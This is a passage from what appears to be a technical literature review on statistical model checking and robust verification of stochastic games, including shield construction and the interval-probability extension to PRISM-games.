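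These intervals apply only to the starting state. The simulations concentrate on actions that look best for each player, and in the cloud model they visited about half of the states. A shield would need an upper bound on the risk in every state an exploring agent might reach, so building one would require sampling much more widely.

Later work has mostly improved the statistics for MDPs. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) extends the guarantees to long-run averages, and *What Are the Odds?* (2024) improves the estimation of transition probabilities. The confidence sequences of Kueffner and colleagues also apply to MDPs, but none of these three methods can predict an opponent's choices.

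*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to solve games whose transition probabilities are given as intervals. It adds a third player, "nature", who picks the probabilities within those intervals. When the other two players have opposite aims, nature sides with the opponent, and solving takes about as long as with exact probabilities. The method rightly keeps the opponent's choices separate from the uncertainty about the probabilities. The user has to supply the intervals and know which transitions can occur, because each of those needs a lower bound above 0.

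A designer with a simulator could learn the probability intervals by choosing both players' actions, solve the game for worst-case risks and apply a threshold to each action's risk. The stated confidence would cover the probabilities but not the list of the opponent's actions, which would remain an assumption.
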